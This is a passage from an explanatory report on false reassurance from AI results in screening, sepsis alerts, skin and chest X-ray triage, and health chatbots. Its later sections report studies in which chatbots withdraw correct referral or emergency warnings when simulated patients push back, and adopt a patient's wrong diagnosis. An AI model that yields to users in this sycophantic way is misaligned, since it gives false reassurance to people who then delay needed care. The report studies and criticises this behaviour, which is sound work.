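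It passed narrowly. The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the control group's, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.65 to 1.18 times. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more, which is 70 fewer to 28 more in a programme that screens 100,000 women. Allegretto's article opens by saying that AI reduces interval cancers by 12%, but the trial did not show a reduction (p = 0.41).

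The trial tested the scores, marks and reading rules together, so it can't show what would happen if a hospital kept the single reader but used weaker software or left out the marks. It used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, and 11 of its 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year. The radiologists had less than two years to get used to the system. The gain in detection rose from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% overall, which Hernström and colleagues think may reflect practice and growing trust. Over a longer period, that trust could also make radiologists less careful with low scores.

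The women did not know which group they were in, so they could not respond to a low AI score. Like NHS-Galleri, the trial therefore did not measure how the score affects patients' behaviour.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, discusses MASAI alongside two other prospective studies. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which a single radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised cancer detection by 13.8%. The review advises against relying on a combined figure, because the studies addressed different questions.

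### When a sepsis alarm stays silent

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and delaying treatment can be fatal. Many hospitals run software that scans patients' records and alerts staff to possible cases. When the software sends no alert, staff may not think of that as a result.

When an alarm misses many cases, clinicians can infer little from the absence of an alert. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested an early sepsis model from Epic, an American supplier of hospital records software, on their own hospital's patients. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. About 7% of hospital stays involved sepsis, and the risk was still about 5% when the model gave no alert. Epic later overhauled the model.

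#### A randomised trial of alerts

SCREEN, published in JAMA in 2025 by Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, is the largest randomised trial of sepsis alerts. An appraisal by Critical Care Reviews describes its design and results. The trial covered 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals. Its alert used a simple rule instead of machine learning. It fired when a patient had at least two of three warning signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) within 12 hours. The software ran on every ward from the start, but wards started showing the alerts to staff at different times, in random order.

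Before adjustment, 3.2% of patients on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on the other wards. After adjustment for time and for differences between wards, patients on the alert wards were 15% less likely to die. Adjustment makes sense because wards switched to alerts during the pandemic and never switched back, so the alert wards had more patients with COVID-19 on admission (11.8% compared with 5.2%). But the benefit appears only after adjustment, so it depends on the statistical model being right. Patients on the alert wards also had more resuscitation calls and were more likely to start dialysis.

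The alert fired for about 15% of patients on the alert wards, and the other 85% had a low result. The trial counted their deaths too, so its result already includes any harm from misplaced reassurance. Researchers could also measure that harm separately, because the software ran on the control wards without alerting staff, and they can identify the patients there for whom it would not have fired. If the absence of an alert makes staff less watchful, patients with low results should do worse on the alert wards than on the control wards, once the analysis allows for the pandemic.

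Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*, studied four English hospital groups before and after they introduced sepsis screening tools. Deaths among patients with serious infections fell in all four. After the researchers adjusted for patient mix and existing trends, the fall that could be linked to digital alerts was statistically significant in only one. Of the 85 hospital groups in their survey with electronic records, 59 used digital sepsis alerts, mostly based on simple vital-sign scores. The researchers found no sign that any used a data-driven algorithm, so this evidence is a limited guide to AI alerts, which may miss different patients.

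#### Most missed children had set off the alert

Some patients are harmed even though the alert fires. In *Analysis of Missed Sepsis Patients in a Pediatric Emergency Department*, Souganidis, Abbadessa and colleagues (2022) studied a children's hospital that used an alert based on vital signs. Over three years, staff treated 919 children under the hospital's sepsis procedure. They did not use it for another 53 children who had severe sepsis and needed intensive care within 24 hours.

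| What happened with the alert | Missed children |
|---|---|
| It fired, and staff met and decided against sepsis treatment | 13 |
| It fired, and the record shows no response to it | 28 |
| It did not fire | 12 |

The alert had fired for 41 of the 53 missed children (77%). Even if staff would have caught all of the other 12 without the software, the lack of an alert could explain fewer than a quarter of the missed cases. A more sensitive alert would do little for the 28 children whose records show no response to the existing one, and if it also raised more false alarms, staff might ignore more alerts. The missed children were much less likely to get antibiotics promptly and about four times as likely to need drugs to support their circulation.

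The study probably understates how much silence contributes to missed cases in general, because it counted only children who became very ill within a day. Those children were more likely than others to have abnormal vital signs when they arrived. A child with normal readings who got worse two days later would not be among the 53.

#### A screen that answered a different question

*Failed Interpretation of Screening Tool* (Cable, Murphy and Martin, 2017) describes a case in which a low result delayed treatment. An 88-year-old man came to an emergency department with back pain. His oxygen level was low, and his chest X-ray suggested either fluid from heart failure or early pneumonia. The emergency doctor considered antibiotics but held off because the patient looked well and the hospital's new screening system had not flagged sepsis. The doctor who admitted him also put off antibiotics, partly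 for the same reason, and prescribed drugs for heart failure.

The next morning he was confused, his blood pressure had dropped and his breathing was much worse. Tests found E. coli in his blood and sputum, and he died within days. The case can't show whether antibiotics on the first day would have saved him.

Cable and colleagues point out that the screen is meant to detect organ failure caused by infection, not infection itself. Both doctors had thought pneumonia possible, and a negative sepsis screen was weak evidence against it. None of the widely used screening tools would have flagged him on arrival. Older people are also more likely to have a serious infection without a fever, as he did. The result may have been accurate for what the tool measured at that moment, but his doctors used it to judge whether he had an infection and did not reconsider it overnight.

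Cable and colleagues recommend that hospitals explain to staff what a sepsis screen is for. Hospitals could also display "no signs of organ failure at 14:10" instead of "negative". This would make it harder to mistake the result for an all-clear on infection and show how old it is.

### Results that no clinician checks

Some systems now accept a low AI result without any clinician looking at the case. In MASAI, by contrast, a radiologist read even the lowest-scoring mammograms, and a doctor still sees a patient whose sepsis alarm has not gone off. Leaving clinicians out avoids the risk that they become less careful because the software found nothing, but it also means nobody can catch a miss before the patient leaves.

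#### Skin lesions

DERM is an AI system from the British company Skin Analytics that assesses close-up photographs of skin lesions. In England, a general practitioner who suspects skin cancer refers the patient urgently, and staff photograph the lesion. If DERM labels it benign, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist looking at the picture. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* says this could take around 30% of cases off the pathway. The NHS made more than 650,000 urgent skin cancer referrals in 2023/24.

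NICE's *Committee discussion* cites company data from NHS services in which DERM had a sensitivity of 97% for skin cancer overall and 95% for melanoma. In two studies, DERM's sensitivity was 94% compared with 97% for dermatologists who assessed photographs, and 96% compared with 94% for dermatologists who saw patients in person. The margins of error overlapped in both. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, a study of DERM's first three months at a hospital in north-west England, found a sensitivity of 95.3%, compared with 88.5% for dermatologists.

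About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer. If DERM has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 42%, the figure in the company's economic model, then among 10,000 lesions it would miss 30 of the 600 cancers and correctly clear 3,948 of the 9,400 other lesions. A cleared lesion would therefore have a 0.75% chance of being cancer (30 in 3,978). This is well below the 3% at which NICE recommends urgent referral, but discharge calls for a lower threshold because it can end care altogether.

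An estimate cited by NICE suggests that having a dermatologist review the lesions DERM clears would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98% and catch 18 of the 30 missed cancers. At two NHS hospital groups, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharges. At that rate, up to 2,000 of the 3,978 patients would stay on the pathway, or roughly 100 for each extra cancer found. This ratio is only a rough guide because the figures come from different places, but it shows why the NHS would like to do without the review.

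The sensitivity figures may be too high. Only 27,747 of the 85,955 lesions in the company's data had outcomes that could be used to calculate sensitivity, so a missed cancer among the rest would not be counted. One of the studies treated a single dermatologist's opinion as the correct diagnosis for lesions that nobody had biopsied.

NICE's committee at first recommended more research before the NHS used DERM. After an appeal, NICE approved it for three years while the company and hospitals collect more evidence. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* requires regular monitoring of DERM's accuracy and a clinician's review for everyone with black or brown skin, because the studies included very few such patients. NHS England also asks hospitals to obtain informed consent and consider having a clinician check DERM's results when they first introduce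 it. Discharged patients are advised to keep watching the lesion and seek help if it changes.

That advice matters because the result covers only the photographed lesion. A dermatologist who sees the patient in person can examine the rest of the skin and may find a cancer the patient had not noticed, although NICE's experts said that clinics are often too busy for this. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are unsuitable for DERM, for example because hair covers them or they are on the palms, soles or nails.

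#### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, which received European approval in 2022, reports chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* describes a test on X-rays from 1,529 Danish patients. The software identified 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists' original reports. For X-rays with critical findings, the figures were 99.8% and 93.5%.

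Even so, the software's "normal" reports were less reliable than a reader might expect from the 99.1% figure. It reported 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones as normal, so 10 of its 130 normal reports, or 7.7%, were wrong. The rate is high because nearly three-quarters of the patients had abnormal X-rays. Only one of the ten missed X-rays had a critical finding, and many abnormalities on a chest X-ray need no treatment, so the severity of the misses matters as much as their number.

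Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a different product on 63,083 X-rays at five NHS hospital sites for a year, without letting its output affect care. It labelled 12,422 of them normal. Experts reviewed the cases where it disagreed with radiologists' reports and found 31 clinically significant misses. The paper reports a miss rate of 0.05% of all the X-rays. For a patient whose X-ray the software has cleared, the relevant rate is 0.25% of those labelled normal, or about 1 in 400. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a test of ChestLink in which 15 of 9,821 normal reports, or about 1 in 650, differed from the clinician's report in a clinically significant way.

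RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes a Danish study of 1,961 patients in which the AI's misses were, on average, more serious than the radiologists'. The lead researcher, Louis Plesner, thinks this is because radiologists take the patient's situation into account. Patients would therefore be worse off if a hospital set the software to miss as many abnormal X-rays as its radiologists do. Plesner concludes that software that reports normal scans on its own has to be more sensitive than a radiologist. When set to catch at least 98% of abnormal X-rays, the software made fewer critical misses than the radiologists' reports and could still correctly report between a quarter and a half of the unremarkable X-rays as normal.

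### Fewer mammograms for women at low risk

A low score can also reduce care over years. In the United States, the WISDOM trial randomly assigned 28,372 women aged 40 to 74 to annual mammograms or a schedule based on each woman's risk. Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues reported the results in December 2025 in *Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening*. To estimate risk for women in the risk-based group, the researchers combined an established statistical model with tests of nine genes and a score based on many common genetic variants.

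| Risk group | Share of the risk-based group | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 2% | Mammogram and MRI scan in turn, every six months |
| Elevated | 8% | Mammogram every year |
| Average | 63% | Mammogram every two years |
| Lowest | 27% | No screening until age 50, or until risk rises |

The lowest-risk group was women in their forties with less than a 1.3% risk of breast cancer over the next five years. It included most women of that age (3,694 of 5,209). The researchers recalculated each woman's risk from a yearly questionnaire, so she did not have to rely on an old score for a decade.

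After a median of about five years, 21 women in the risk-based group and 31 in the annual group had been diagnosed with breast cancer at stage IIB or later, when survival is markedly worse. The rates were 30 and 48 per 100,000 women per year. WISDOM was another non-inferiority trial, and its margin was an increase of 50 on the same scale, more than the annual group's entire rate. The data ruled out an increase of more than about four per 100,000 women per year, which is much stronger evidence than the trial required.

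However, the two groups had mammograms at similar rates. The annual group had 47 mammograms per 100 women per year, when full attendance would have meant about 100, and the risk-based group had 43. Many women with low or average scores were screened more often than the researchers advised. Between 45% and 60% of participants followed their schedule in the early years, and only 20% to 30% did later. If both groups are screened about equally often, their cancer rates will be similar too, and the risk-based schedule will pass a non-inferiority test whether or not it is safe.

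The researchers told these low-scoring women that they could safely have less screening, but many did not cut back. The theory of false reassurance might suggest otherwise. Esserman and colleagues point to other advice the women were receiving, including letters from clinics that urged a mammogram every year. A low score may have more effect where one national programme sends all the invitations and stops inviting low-risk women.

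Overall figures can also hide harm to low-risk women, because women with high scores received more screening than usual. Any late-stage cancers this prevented could offset some extra ones among women who skipped screening. None of the women in the highest-risk group had a late-stage cancer. Women in the lowest-risk group developed invasive breast cancer at a rate of 169 per 100,000 per year, compared with 233 in the average-risk group. Across the risk-based group, 32 women had a cancer found through symptoms, compared with 25 in the annual group, a difference that could be due to chance.

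The fairest test would compare low-risk women in the risk-based group with equally low-risk women who had annual mammograms. The researchers did not offer genetic tests to the annual group, so they can match women only on the statistical model, which leaves out the genetic part of the score. WISDOM also relied on women to report their own cancers, although checks against cancer registries suggest that it missed few. Results from MyPeBS, a European trial of risk-based screening, are due in 2027, and the researchers plan to pool the data from both trials.

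## Chatbots that tell people their symptoms can wait

Low results in hospitals and screening programmes come from images, blood samples or readings that staff have taken, but a chatbot usually has only what a person types. From a description of a symptom, it infers what might be causing it and how urgent it is, then recommends, for example, resting at home or seeing a doctor next week. If the person objects, the advice may change. Usually no clinician sees the conversation. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional.

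False reassurance can start at any point in the conversation. The person may leave out an important detail. The chatbot may have the right facts but underestimate the danger and advise less urgent care than the condition needs, which is called under-triage. Or it may give correct advice and then withdraw it when the person objects. Most research has tested how chatbots judge urgency from a full description, because that is the easiest part to test.

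### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published the results in Nature Medicine in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

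The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as blood values and oxygen levels. Three doctors independently used published guidelines to decide how urgently the patient in each of the resulting 60 vignettes needed care, and they agreed almost perfectly. Half of the vignettes had a single right answer, while the other half were borderline, so either of two neighbouring levels of urgency counted as right.

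The researchers gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each vignette and collected 960 answers. The versions combined four details: whether the patient was Black, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether friends or family had played the symptoms down, and whether something such as a lack of insurance or transport made it hard to get care. The researchers told the chatbot to rely only on the message, choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask questions first, and state its confidence as a percentage.

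These are the results for the vignettes with a single right answer:

| Right advice | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

In all 33 of its wrong answers to emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, a delay that can be dangerous. One patient was a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In its explanations, the chatbot mentioned warning signs and then pointed out that the patient could still speak in full sentences, which it described as "reassuring" in one answer. Another patient, aged 23, had diabetic ketoacidosis, in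 which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. In some answers, the chatbot correctly named the condition but still recommended seeing a doctor within two days, although guidelines treat it as an emergency.

ChatGPT Health also made the opposite error, recommending medical care in 65% of answers for patients who could safely stay at home. The figure was 95% when the message contained symptoms alone and 34% when it also contained test results. Most people with a harmless complaint have no test results to type in, so they would probably get too little reassurance from it.

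Ramaswamy and colleagues also reported that advice shifted when friends or family had played the symptoms down, with an odds ratio of 11.7. This result applies only to the borderline vignettes, where the chatbot's answer differed from its usual one 3.3% of the time without such a comment and 13.3% of the time with it. (The odds ratio is larger than one calculated from these percentages because it compares answers to the same vignette.) Only 21 of the 40 changed answers moved towards less urgent care, according to the researchers' reply to the journal's reviewers. Almost all of the borderline answers stayed within the range the doctors had accepted.

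When a case had a single right answer and the patient needed care within two days, the relative's comment had no clear effect on under-triage (13% with the comment, 18% without). Such a comment can therefore change a close decision, but the study offers little evidence that it makes the chatbot miss emergencies. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no detectable effect either, although the data could not rule out a large effect of race.

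According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health to direct people at high risk of suicide to a crisis line. Users have no way to know when a banner with the crisis line should have appeared but didn't. In the study's seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 answers, and it did not appear more reliably in the more dangerous scenarios.

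### What the 52% rests on

The study has 960 answers, but the 52% error rate comes from only 64 of them. Those 64 cover two emergencies, asthma and ketoacidosis, each in two versions and 16 forms. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that the 16 forms barely changed the answers, so the study had effectively run fewer than 960 separate tests.

During the review, the team added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers about them. Across all six emergencies, it under-triaged the patient in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%, compared with 52% for the original two. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the chatbot would miss an emergency in real use, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose.

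OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse, a British magazine for general practitioners. The study's prompts asked for a single-letter answer and told the chatbot not to ask questions, which real users don't do. Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that error rates in real use would be at least as high as theirs, because real messages are less complete and less clear.

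Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the evaluation format matters. They ran the 60 original vignettes, without the 16 variations, through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They did not retest ChatGPT Health, which was not available in their region. They work at Macquarie University and for the public health service in New South Wales, and report no funding or competing interests.

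| Message and answer format | Emergencies under-triaged | All vignettes, advice in the accepted range |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter | 17% | 82% |
| Original wording, free answer | 35% | 81% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, free answer | 50% | 79% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, one letter | 21% | 84% |

The 50% comes largely from the scoring, so it does little to confirm the original result. Two language models converted the free-form answers into the four levels based on the main recommendation, ignoring any conditions attached to it. A typical answer to the ketoacidosis vignette without test results told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, to get seen today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. The models mostly scored such answers as "24 to 48 hours". Of the 48 free-form answers to the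 emergencies, 34 made the next step depend on something the patient had to check or report.

A patient who has a meter and reads that answer to the end is probably safe, but one who remembers only "get seen today" may delay care by several hours. It is too harsh to score the answer as a plain failure, but a score of success assumes that patients read carefully.

The answer format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used an asthma case that a language model had written under a doctor's direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to choose a lettered option, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. In the first version of their paper, the team concluded that natural conversation restored the models' performance, but they dropped that general claim after the larger test.

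The replication has weaknesses too. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so the researchers can't tell how much of each difference came from the advice and how much from the scoring. A single doctor checked the rewritten messages and a sample of the answers.

#### What survives

ChatGPT Health advised the asthma patient to wait a day or two in 28 of 32 answers. When the message contained only symptoms, the six other models mostly gave the same advice in every format. Doctors disagree about whether this advice is a mistake. The doctor who checked the replication did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for someone who could speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses.

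The errors on ketoacidosis are harder to defend. When the message included test results, ChatGPT Health recommended waiting in five of 16 answers, while the six other models recommended the emergency department every time, in every format. This suggests a weakness in the product as OpenAI had set it up in January 2026. The finding that ChatGPT Health too often gave urgent advice for harmless complaints also stands, though it is based on only four scenarios.

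The 52% rate of missed emergencies does not hold generally. Suppose that one in 100 people who ask a chatbot about a symptom has an emergency, and that the chatbot needlessly sends 10% of the others to hospital. If it misses 52% of emergencies, one in 172 people it advises to wait has an emergency. If it misses 17%, one in 525 does. Either way, nearly everyone who waits will be fine, so users can't learn from their own experience which rate is correct.

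### Psychiatric emergencies

Psychiatric emergencies are a harder test in one respect, because a blood value or oxygen reading can seldom confirm them. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 vignettes, a quarter of them emergencies. Of the 415 answers to emergencies, 23 (5.5%, with a margin of error from 1.8% to 15.9%) under-triaged the case. All 23 recommended care within 24 to 48 hours. When a panel of clinicians judged which cases were emergencies, the under-triage rate was 8.1%.

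In explaining these errors, the chatbots often recognised that the person was getting much worse, but justified a wait because there was no active suicidal intent or current violence. As in the asthma case, the missing textbook sign seems to have outweighed the signs that were present. The chatbots' stated confidence did not help identify the errors, since it was high for all 23 of them and for 96% of answers overall.

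Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 (97%) were too urgent. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to send more people to care they did not need. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order and differed mainly in where they set the cutoffs between levels. Part of the under-triage rate therefore depends on the cutoff for recommending urgent care, which a developer can lower, though more people would then make needless visits. Under-triage rates also differ between products. Weilnhammer and colleagues note that OpenEvidence, another medical AI system, under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies in the test used on ChatGPT Health.

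The UK AI Security Institute funded the study, and Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings. Two of the authors work for Microsoft, which makes the Copilot Health assistant. Language models that were among the 15 tested wrote both the vignettes and the patients' messages. Each message contained every relevant fact, and the median message was 564 words long.

### What people leave out

Real descriptions are likely to be much shorter. *Study Reveals Dangerous Flaw in AI Symptom Checkers* (Bartsch, 2026) describes an experiment that Moritz Reis and Wilfried Kunde of the University of Würzburg led with hospitals in Berlin and the University of Cambridge. They asked 500 people to write a report about an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms, telling some that a doctor would read it and others that a chatbot would. Reports for the doctor averaged 256 characters and reports for the chatbot 229,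 or about 40 words. The chatbot reports were also less useful for judging urgency, including those by people who had the symptoms.

Kunde suggests that many people expect a machine to match them to a standard pattern, so they see little point in describing what is particular to them. The difference in length is only about five words, but its effect depends on what people leave out. The account includes no claim that this changed the advice anyone received.

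In the replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, models made more triage errors when they were given only symptoms, and under-triage, the dangerous kind, increased more than advice that was too urgent. In free answers to messages written in a patient's style, scorers recorded under-triage 34 times when the vignettes included test results and 103 times when they gave symptoms alone. Advice that was too urgent rose from 76 cases to 94.

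Hua and colleagues tested whether chatbots ask questions, as a doctor would, when a patient gives too little information. They built 500 cases in which a patient reveals information in up to three stages. After each stage, the right response might be to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, a routine appointment or urgent care. They tested 11 models and told them to be brief, safe and focused on what to do. When the right response was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of the answers did so. The models often recommended care too early, so the usual result was an unnecessary appointment rather than false reassurance.

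An answer can also mislead when it includes all the relevant information. When Hua and colleagues typed that they felt dizzy and asked what to do, ChatGPT advised them to sit down and sip water, gave a long list of signs that call for an ambulance, listed common harmless causes, and then asked some questions. Someone who hopes for a mild explanation can find one in such a reply. The Swiss patient with double vision also got an answer that combined reassurance with advice to contact his doctor, and he acted on the reassurance.

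The benchmark has the same scoring problem as the ChatGPT Health replication, because a language model had to classify each mixed answer as a single action. That model, GPT-5.5, had also helped write the cases.

### When the person pushes back

People who don't want to see a doctor may argue with a chatbot that advises them to go. Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy, so a chatbot that gave a correct warning can end up falsely reassuring them.

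The clearest test concerns obstructive sleep apnoea, in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep. Untreated, it raises the risk of high blood pressure and stroke, and it can make people fall asleep while driving. RT (2026), a magazine for respiratory professionals, reports simulations that Deeban Ratneswaran of Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust in London presented at a European congress. The researchers wrote seven patient profiles, all of which met the criteria for a specialist sleep study, and ran 700 conversations with the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. The patient cooperated in half the conversations, and in the rest gave the same medical facts but played them down and resisted a referral.

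| Patient | Conversations in which the referral advice survived |
|---|---|
| Cooperative | 350 of 350 (100%) |
| Reluctant | 225 of 350 (64%) |
| Reluctant, textbook severe case | 22% |
| Reluctant, had already dozed off while driving | 32% |

The chatbots gave the right advice to every cooperative patient, but with reluctant patients they were least likely to keep giving it in some of the most serious cases. Each of the seven profiles had about 50 conversations with a reluctant patient, so the percentages for single profiles are rough, but the gap between 22% and 64% is too large to be due to chance. Sleep apnoea is seldom an emergency, and many patients could wait a few weeks without harm, but the driver could not.

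*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in health chatbots already in use on WhatsApp, including a hearing service in South Africa and a diabetes coach for women in Kenya. The researchers used a language model to play patients based on each service's real users, for more than 5,000 turns of conversation. The chatbots first recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy, but then weakened their warnings. One simulated woman, 32 weeks pregnant, reported that her baby was moving less. When she added that she had felt a couple of small movements earlier and that babies sleep a lot, the chatbot answered that this "can be normal".

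Some objections to seeking care are evidence about the risk, and a good nurse would take them into account. Suppose that bleeding in pregnancy has a 10% chance of signalling something dangerous, and that the threshold for going to hospital is 2%. The remark that the bleeding has stopped would justify waiting only if its likelihood ratio were about 0.18 or lower, which would make it stronger evidence than a negative result from test A (likelihood ratio 0.22). The remark that a partner is still at work has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the risk estimate. A chatbot that drops its warning after either remark is treating the wish to wait as evidence.

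The Kenyan service at first preserved the warning in only two of nine such scenarios. It did so in all nine after the team rewrote the instructions and repaired the surrounding software. The language model did not cause some of the failures. In one case, the chatbot raised a concern about high blood pressure after a birth, but the software closed the session when the woman sent a polite reply.

The repair was less complete in South Africa. A parent described a child with signs of meningitis, a dangerous infection around the brain, and asked whether the clinic could wait until morning. The improved chatbot refused seven times to say that the visit could wait, but never recommended anything more urgent than going to a clinic or pharmacy soon. Mittal and colleagues include staff of UserTrace, whose testing method the paper presents, and of the organisations that run the chatbots. They added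 scenarios to each round in response to earlier failures, so the improvement may be smaller with patients who argue in new ways.

A chatbot can change its diagnosis just because the patient disagrees. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, gave nine models 1,391 cases in which a simulated patient insisted on a diagnosis without adding any medical facts. When the diagnosis was wrong, the models adopted it in 23.2% of conversations on average. Newer models did better. When the wrong diagnosis was plausible, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Simulated patients who expressed mild doubt without naming a diagnosis changed the model's leading diagnosis more often than most who argued for one. The experiment didn't measure urgency, so it can't show how often these changes would have led someone to wait.

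In the ChatGPT Health study, by contrast, a comment from friends or family seldom changed the advice. The comment was part of a single message, and the chatbot answered once. In the simulations, the patient rejected advice the chatbot had already given, and could do so repeatedly. A test with one message and one answer would miss most of this problem.

Ordinary user feedback would not reveal this either. Mittal and colleagues cite evidence that people rate agreeable answers as better and more trustworthy, so a woman who has just talked a chatbot out of sending her to hospital is likely to be pleased with the chatbot.

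### What people do after the advice

OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew (2026), but people do act on what chatbots tell them. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Dynamics of AI Trust and Health Care Delays Among Adults*, surveyed 2,460 adults in China between December 2024 and May 2025. When asked whether advice from ChatGPT had ever caused them to postpone or cancel medical care, 285 (11.6%) said yes. Only 1,525 participants had ever used AI for health advice. If all 285 were among them, about 19% of those users said yes.

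People who trusted AI more were slightly more likely to report delaying care. Each extra point on the trust scale was associated with 9% higher odds of a delay, with a margin of error from zero to 18%. Frequency of AI use had a stronger link, with 39% higher odds per step. Neither figure shows that AI caused the delays. People who dislike doctors, or can't easily afford them, may both consult AI more often and put off appointments more often. Part of the link may also come from how the scales were scored, because people who had never used AI for health advice were given a zero and could hardly have delayed care because of it.

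The researchers work at hospitals in Changsha and Shanghai, and Chinese public research funds paid for the study. They recruited through social media and hospital websites, so the sample probably includes many people who are comfortable with technology. Fierce Pharma's *AI medical advice changes care decisions of most users* reports a larger figure from an American survey by the company eHealth. Of the roughly 500 respondents who had asked AI for medical advice, 36% had decided against seeking care because of the answer.

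Neither survey shows whether the delays were mistakes. Someone who cancels an appointment for a cold after reading that colds pass has been correctly reassured. To tell correct reassurance from false reassurance, researchers need to know what people did and have a doctor judge whether it was right.

Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *From Advice to Action*, came closer to this in a study published in NEJM AI. It followed people who used Ada, an AI symptom checker, in the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private healthcare network. Ada's report lists likely conditions with probabilities and recommends a level of care. The researchers asked 1,470 adults what they planned to do before they saw the report, then checked CUF's records for the next 14 days and emailed those who had not visited. They learned both the plan and the outcome for 717 people:

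| | Plan before the report | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Home or pharmacist | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Primary care doctor | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Specialist | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Emergency department | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Not sure | 13.0% | – |

In all, 28.9% ended up with less urgent care than they had planned and 17.2% with more urgent care. Use of the emergency department rose. For people who did not go there, senior CUF doctors, who did not know what Ada had recommended, judged 30% of the original plans appropriate, compared with 64% of what people actually did. These results seem at first to show the opposite of false reassurance.

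The advice may explain only part of the drop in specialist visits. Right after reading the report, 57% of people intended to see a specialist, up from 53% before, yet far fewer eventually did. Something later must have changed what they did, perhaps the booking buttons that the app showed next or the wait for a specialist. The study had no comparison group without Ada, and people often don't follow their plans anyway. A trial could randomly offer the symptom checker to some people with new symptoms and compare everyone's records. Results for Ada would still not carry over to other tools, since the accuracy of symptom checkers ranged from about 12% to 90% in a 2025 review, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*.

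The people most likely to have been falsely reassured are also missing from the results. Users had to click through to the care options and share their report with CUF to take part, and those who had decided to stay at home had little reason to do so. Only 1,470 of the 33,746 people invited ended up in the study. Of those, 749 neither visited CUF nor answered the email. If all 749 stayed at home, then more than half of the participants did, rather than the 7% in the table. Some surely went to other doctors, but we can't tell how many from the study.

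Germany's research ministry funded the study. Its most direct evidence on false reassurance comes from the 96 people who had planned to go to an emergency department. After the report, 37 of them chose something less urgent. Doctors assessed 29 of these cases and judged that 27 had been right to stay away. The error rate was therefore 7%, though the data are compatible with rates from 2% to 22%. Doctors did not assess the other eight, or the people who treated themselves at home, because they left no medical notes to review.

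## Explaining low risk and its uncertainty to patients

Ada's report gave users probabilities as well as advice, but many patients get only a word, such as "negative" or "normal". How a message presents a risk affects how likely the disease seems to the reader, how much they worry and sometimes what they plan to do. Very little of the research on wording concerns AI, but laboratories, doctors and models give patients the same kinds of words and numbers.

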